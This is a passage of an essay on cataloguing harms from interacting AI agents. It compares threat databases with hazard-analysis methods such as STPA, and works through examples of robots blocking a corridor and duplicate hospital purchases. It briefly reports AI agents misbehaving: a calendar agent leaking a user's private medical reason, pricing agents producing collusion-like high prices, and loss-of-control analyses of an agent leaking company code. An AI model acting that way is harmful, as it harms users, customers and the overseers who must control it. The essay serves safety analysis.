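Schroeder de Witt and colleagues criticise Microsoft's taxonomy and ATLAS for focusing mainly on what an attacker can do to a system of agents. They widen the idea of an attacker in order to model behaviour that emerges between agents. Their list of potential attackers ranges from governments and criminals to "simply unintentionally misbehaving agents". They also propose recording the source of intent, which may be a person's explicit goal, something an agent learned, or a mixture.

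Maintainers of threat databases have a good reason to record whether a harm came from a person or from behaviour an agent learned. The damage may look the same in each case, but the remedy differs. The company can restrict access if a person is responsible, but if an agent learned the behaviour, someone has to change what its training rewards or watch what it does. This is a useful reply to the worst-case argument from people who generally favour worst-case thinking.

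However, "unintentional attacker" is close to a contradiction, and the term doesn't fit the corridor example, where neither robot misbehaves. The survey includes conflicts between agents with different goals and accidental leaks of private data, but many of its categories still have names like "swarm attacks" and "cascade attacks". Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful coordination has no adversary. They say that such failures "blur the line between attack and accident", but a responder still has to know whether there is an attacker to lock out.

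Trend Micro observed in 2024 that accidental risks often match no ATLAS technique. It wanted to combine information about causes with the context of an attack, and it praised MIT's causal scheme, which codes each harm by entity, intent and timing. A database that used such codes could include both accidents and attacks, but a single code for intent may not fit every agent involved.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer, more flexible scheme. It labels each threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary through which it enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the kind of agent system in which researchers have tested it. A threat can have more than one label of each kind. But the scheme defines a boundary by the adversarial information or authority that crosses it, and its labels don't record the order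 of events, without which a record of Amazon's outage would be almost useless.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) defines harm as damage done "either intentionally or not" and sorts it into 66 types, with a separate classification of victims. Overcharged customers would fit easily as buyers who lost money. The taxonomy would help a database editor describe their loss, but not explain how two agents caused it.

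### A record for the corridor

An ATLAS record links a mitigation to an attack technique, and the technique to an attacker's goal. An extended record could link the mitigation to a condition that must hold for the harm to occur. Here is an extended record for the two delivery robots.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Blockage between robots with different passing rules |
| Actor (optional) | None found after investigation |
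| Agents | Two delivery robots from different manufacturers, both working as specified |
| Interaction pattern | Miscoordination |
| Triggering conditions | 1. The robots meet head-on. 2. The corridor has room for only two robots side by side. 3. One keeps left and the other keeps right. 4. Neither changes sides. |
| Observable signs | Both robots stand still, face to face, for over ten seconds and report no fault. Pairs from the same manufacturer pass normally. |
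| Harm | Late deliveries, possibly of medicines |
| Evidence | Simulation of a similar clash between driving models |
| Mitigations | For condition 1, make corridors one-way. For condition 3, set one passing rule for the building. For condition 4, make blocked robots back off and choose a side at random. |
| Related weakness | Interpretation Conflict (CWE) |

The blockage needs all four conditions, so anyone using the record can prevent it by removing whichever one they control. A hospital that can't reprogram its robots can still make a corridor one-way, and a manufacturer that doesn't control the building can add the random choice.

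The actor field needs a "none found" value for cases where investigators looked for an attacker and found no sign of one. This value has to be separate from "unknown", which ATLAS uses for unidentified attackers, and from an empty field, which would mean only that nobody had filled it in.

The record can also describe an attack. If an intruder reprogrammed one robot to keep right, an editor would name the intruder and link to the ATLAS technique. The existing conditions and mitigations would stay, and the editor would add better authentication as a mitigation for condition 3. Defenders could see which measures work with or without an attacker and which only keep the intruder out.

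Amazon's outage fits this format too. The conditions would include two Enactors running at the same time, a check that happens only once, a long delay, and a clean-up that can delete a plan still in use. Because the order matters, the editor would have to number the events as well as the conditions.

### What the extra records would cost

Listing accidents alongside attacks would make some comparisons misleading. Suppose a company has tested its defences against 81 of the roughly 101 techniques in ATLAS, or 80%. If MITRE added 40 accident records and the company had tested none of them, its coverage would drop to 57%, although it would be no easier to attack. MITRE could avoid this by keeping separate totals, but every product that imports the data would have to keep them separate too.

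Also, if the actor is optional in a database entry, a company that has suffered a break-in may prefer to report it as an accident. The company could truthfully write "none found" after hardly looking, so editors would need to ask what the investigators had checked.

Vagueness is a bigger problem. For the pricing agents, the conditions for high prices might be that there are few sellers, each can see the other's prices, and each wants long-run profit. Many high streets that look competitive meet all three conditions. A record that fits shops whether or not they collude would give a defender little to act on, much like CWE-435.

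Editors could limit records to harms that someone can produce by setting up the conditions and stop by removing one of them. The robots and the Enactors would pass this test. The pricing agents would pass only in part. Researchers have repeatedly produced high prices in simulations, but the results changed with the model, the prompt and the number of sellers. An editor could write a precise record about two GPT-4 agents with a particular prompt, but it would be of little use to a shop that runs a newer model.

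These harms would also be harder to detect than many attacks. An intruder often has to do something unusual, such as reading passwords from memory, whereas benign agents cause harm through routine actions. Suppose a hospital's robots meet 10,000 times a month and 20 of those meetings end in a blockage. An alarm that sounds when two robots stand still face to face might catch 19 of the 20. If it also sounds in 2% of the other meetings, because robots stop for patients and lifts, it produces about 200 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in eleven is real.

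The hospital could ignore pairs from the same manufacturer and cases where a person is standing nearby. If that cut the false alarms to about 20, roughly half of all alarms would be real. But the hospital would need live data from both manufacturers' robots in a comparable format, which neither manufacturer needs to provide for its own robots to work.

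## Hazard analysis as another way to record these harms

A database record has to be useful to many organisations, which is difficult when a harm depends on the details of one corridor or one market. Hazard analysis avoids this difficulty by examining one system at a time. Safety engineers decide which outcomes would be unacceptable, then work out how the system could produce them, with or without an attacker.

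### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to slow its descent with engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. According to Leveson and Thomas, the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for such sensors, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

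*STPA Primer* calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to one in which a component fails. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers both kinds. It treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when control is inadequate to keep the system within safe limits. The controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It gives commands, receives feedback, and relies on a *process model*, its internal picture of what it controls. The lander's software met its requirements, but its process model was wrong.

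STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such problems in advance. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback they receive.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in particular circumstances. A missing command also counts.
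4. Trace how each unsafe control action could arise, and how a safe command could go wrong on its way.

### Two orders for one refrigerator

Suppose a hospital's pharmacy and outpatient clinic keep vaccines in a shared refrigerator. Each department has an AI purchasing agent, and both agents can spend from the same $20,000 emergency budget without waiting for approval. One night the refrigerator breaks down. Each agent receives the alarm, sees $20,000 in the budget and, as its department wants, orders a new refrigerator for $12,000. The hospital has spent $24,000 and has one refrigerator too many and no money for the next emergency.

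An analyst would start with what the hospital can't accept. It doesn't want to lose money that it needs for other emergencies (L1), and it doesn't want to lose vaccines (L2). Two hazards could lead to these losses:

- H1: The hospital commits emergency money to something it doesn't need or can't afford (L1).
- H2: The hospital has an urgent need and no order that will meet it (L2).

Inverting the hazards gives the constraints for the whole system. The hospital must order whatever it urgently needs, but only once and within the budget. An agent that never bought anything would avoid H1 but cause H2.

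The next step is to draw the control structure, with the finance office at the top. The office sets the budget and spending rules for both agents and receives a report of their spending every morning. The two agents are side by side below it, with no line connecting them. Each can place and cancel orders in the hospital's purchasing system. Each receives the refrigerator's alarm, the status of its own orders, and the remaining budget, which the system updates once an hour.

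Leveson and Thomas say that two controllers sharing one process can act quickly and independently, but may have trouble coordinating. Amazon's Enactors had the same arrangement.

In the third step, the analyst checks whether each command causes a hazard in any of four cases: it is not given, it is given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The table shows four of the results, with a possible cause and a design constraint for each.

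| Unsafe control action | How it could arise | Design constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy agent doesn't order a refrigerator when the clinic agent hasn't ordered one either (H2) | It assumes that the clinic agent will order, as it did last time | One agent is responsible for each shared item, and the other takes over if there is no confirmed order after 15 minutes |
| The clinic agent orders a refrigerator when the pharmacy agent has already ordered one (H1) | It can see only its own department's orders | Both agents can see all emergency orders, and the purchasing system holds back a second order for the same need |
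| An agent places an order after another purchase has used up the money (H1) | The balance it sees is up to an hour old | The purchasing system deducts the price as it accepts an order, and refuses orders that the remaining budget can't cover |
| An agent cancels its order while the other agent is cancelling too (H2) | Both notice the duplicate, and each relies on the other's order | The purchasing system refuses to cancel the last order for an unmet need |

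An order happens at a single moment, so it can't last too long. But if the hospital let agents reserve money while they compared suppliers, a reservation that lasted too long would block other emergency purchases, and one that ended too soon would leave the agent without the money. The analyst therefore has to repeat the third step for any new command that a remedy introduces.

A security team could have derived one of the four constraints from a list of attacks. An intruder might exploit the outdated balance to overspend, much like the attacker who requested two bank transfers at once, so the team has a reason to make the system deduct the money immediately. This would have stopped the second refrigerator order because the budget was small, but with $50,000 available, both orders would have gone through.

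The other three constraints are needed because neither honest agent knows what the other is doing, and someone working from a list of attacks would have no reason to consider that problem. Security advice to restrict each agent's access might discourage the hospital from showing both agents all the orders. Human approval, which ATLAS recommends for some agent actions, wouldn't help if each department's manager approved that department's order.

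An experienced purchasing manager might have thought of these constraints without STPA. But the method also makes the analyst examine commands that seem harmless, such as cancelling an unnecessary order.

### Attackers as one cause among others

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) adapts STPA to security as STPA-Sec. Analysts start with the vulnerable states that lead to losses, not with threats, and ask how the system's structure allows those states.

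In Leveson and Thomas' handbook, the analyst considers attackers mainly in the fourth step, by asking whether an adversary could have caused each flaw in a controller's decisions, its feedback or the delivery of its commands. The method for drawing the control structure and finding unsafe control actions stays the same. In the hospital, an intruder could forge a message that the clinic agent has already ordered a refrigerator, to stop the pharmacy agent from ordering one. The 15-minute rule would still work as long as the intruder couldn't also forge a confirmed order. Authentication would be an additional constraint.

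This is the reverse of ATLAS, where an author needs an attack before adding a remedy. It can also save work. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) argues that controlling one vulnerability may reduce several threats.

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) compares STPA-Sec with two methods for finding threats. STRIDE users draw a diagram of how data moves through a system and look for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The duplicate order fits none of them. CORAS users start with what they want to protect and draw diagrams of threats, vulnerabilities and "unwanted incidents", which could include a duplicate order.

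STRIDE users also estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. STPA has no such step, so the hospital wouldn't learn whether duplicate orders are more likely than missing ones. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to, which accounts for severity but not likelihood.

### Examining one part at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts with a system's parts. The analyst lists the components, asks how and why each could fail, and traces the effects up to the whole system. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 5 on severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiplies the three scores to get a priority number between 1 and 125.

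An FMEA of the hospital would include failures of each agent, such as missing the alarm or ordering the wrong model. But neither agent failed on the night of the breakdown. The analyst might list the hourly balance as a failure of the purchasing system, but the duplicate also required two agents to act on the same alarm. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes FMEA's restriction to a single cause for each effect as a general limitation. This may help explain why Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, which used FMEA, has no entry for two working agents with incompatible rules.

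STPA can also miss hazards. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Sulaman and colleagues got a less one-sided result when they applied STPA and FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system. STPA produced 22 hazards, 11 of which had no match in the FMEA list, and FMEA produced 21, eight of which had no match in the STPA list.

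STPA was better at finding hazards that involve interaction between components. Two of the eleven hazards that only STPA found were of this kind, compared with none of the eight that only FMEA found. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed signals. But FMEA did find some interaction hazards, and the comparison covered only one system. A team with enough time would do well to use both methods.

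### What analysts have found in AI agents

Most of the recent applications to AI concern a single agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that can list and change calendar events and send emails. In its example, which involves no attacker, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues.

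Doshi and colleagues asked what each affected person values and used the answers to define losses. They derived two requirements, that emails must leave out private information unless the user allows it and that the other attendees must promptly hear about every change. They then wrote these as rules precise enough for software outside the agent to enforce. For example, one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

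They tested the rules in a formal model of the system, using a program that checks every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This shows that the rules work in the model, but the team had not yet built the software to enforce them on a real agent. The hospital could use the same approach, because its purchasing system can refuse an order whatever the agents decide.

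Several other analyses deal with loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) studies safeguards against an agent that might leak an AI company's code, and finds causes that less structured methods may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match the abilities of the model in use. If they don't, the system has to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

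In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled prompts that help analysts find causes specific to AI. They say their work does not yet fully address systems with several agents or without a single controller.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has studied groups of agents directly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that all belong to one organisation. They describe six ways in which a group of such agents can fail:

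- Cascading reliability failures: one agent's errors spread through the group.
- Communication failures: agents misinterpret or lose information, or get stuck in a loop of messages.
- Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Conformity bias: agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them.
- Deficient theory of mind: an agent is wrong about what another agent knows, wants or will do.
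- Mixed motives: each agent acts sensibly for its own goal, but the group does worse.

The duplicate order is a case of deficient theory of mind, since each agent acts as if no other agent had received the alarm. If both agents use the same model, they may also be more likely to choose the same response at the same time. Reid and colleagues don't use STPA, but their list could help an analyst with its fourth step. They recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. These tests could also provide some of the evidence about likelihood that STPA lacks.

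Basic STPA can miss interactions too, because analysts usually examine one controller's commands at a time. In a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kopeikin (2024) extended the method to combinations of commands. Analysts use the extension, STPA-Teaming, to find gaps, where no controller acts, and overlaps, where several do. It also covers transfers of authority and disagreements over who has it. STPA-Teaming revealed causes that an earlier analysis had missed in a system of piloted and unmanned aircraft working together.

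The number of combinations doubles with each agent that can order or not order, so two agents give four combinations and ten give 1,024. Kopeikin keeps the number manageable with an algorithm that works at a more abstract level.

### Cost, authority and shared names

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA takes much less time and money than older methods. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as labour-intensive and gives cost, rather than usefulness, as the main limit on one line of research that would build it into engineering. The best evidence on cost comes from a pilot at Google, described by Mylius, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though such judgements are easier in hindsight. The pilot was cheap for a company whose outages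 affect millions of people, but for the hospital, a few weeks of an expert's time could cost more than the extra refrigerator.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that language models could take over repetitive parts of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool built to do this and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included an unlogged model call and a report emailed before anyone had resolved its validation errors. An attacker could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, so an expert would still have to check the results.

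An STPA analysis is also hard to share. The hospital's results depend on its hourly balance and its two agents, and labels such as H1 mean nothing outside the document. A second hospital could make the same discovery without learning of the first hospital's. ATT&CK's shared names solve this problem for attacks. Hospitals could publish recurring patterns in an extended threat record, using the conditions and remedies that the analysis has already produced. They could also link the outdated balance to the CWE entry for outdated checks.

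Somebody also needs the authority to act on the results. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to define the system as the parts its designers have some control over. The pharmacy's manager can't change the clinic's agent or the purchasing system, but the hospital's finance office can, so that office should commission the analysis.

### When nobody owns the whole system

Suppose the pharmacy and the clinic are separate companies that rent rooms in the same building and share the refrigerator. Each now has its own budget, and neither can inspect or reprogram the other's agent. If each company ran STPA only on its own agent, each might find nothing wrong with that agent ordering a refrigerator when the alarm sounds.

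Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, as in the hospital; several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules; or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The two companies could agree in a contract which of them replaces the refrigerator, and keep a shared list of emergency orders for the building. They wouldn't have to reveal their other purchases, but each would have to trust the other to keep the list up to date.

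Without an agreement, the seller might be the only one to see both orders, and it earns more by delivering two refrigerators. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) describes a similar situation on the road, where vehicles from different companies have to interact to drive cooperatively.

An analyst can still draw the control structure, and the drawing may show that a controller is missing. In Leveson and Thomas's example, too many planes might try to land in Chicago at 5 p.m. if every airline chose its own times and routes. Air traffic control prevents this by coordinating all the flights, even if some airlines get a worse route. Leveson and Thomas also count laws, insurance and self-interest as forms of control. For harms between companies, the most useful result of STPA may therefore be a proposal for a new controller or for new powers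 for an existing one. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report serves a similar purpose. It identifies who could act on each risk and describes the gap where no existing organisation can.

For the pricing agents, the obvious controller is a competition authority, which can make rules, investigate and impose fines. One unsafe control action would be failing to investigate while prices stay above the competitive level. The likely cause is poor feedback, because the authority can see the prices but not the sellers' cost data, prompts or agent logs. A suitable constraint would require sellers to keep these records and hand them over on request.

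The authority would also have to act quickly enough. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on AI loss of control that shares its title with Leveson's book, quotes her warning that standards can take years to develop or change. The 300 rounds of the GPT-4 pricing experiments would take less than two weeks in a shop that changed its prices hourly.
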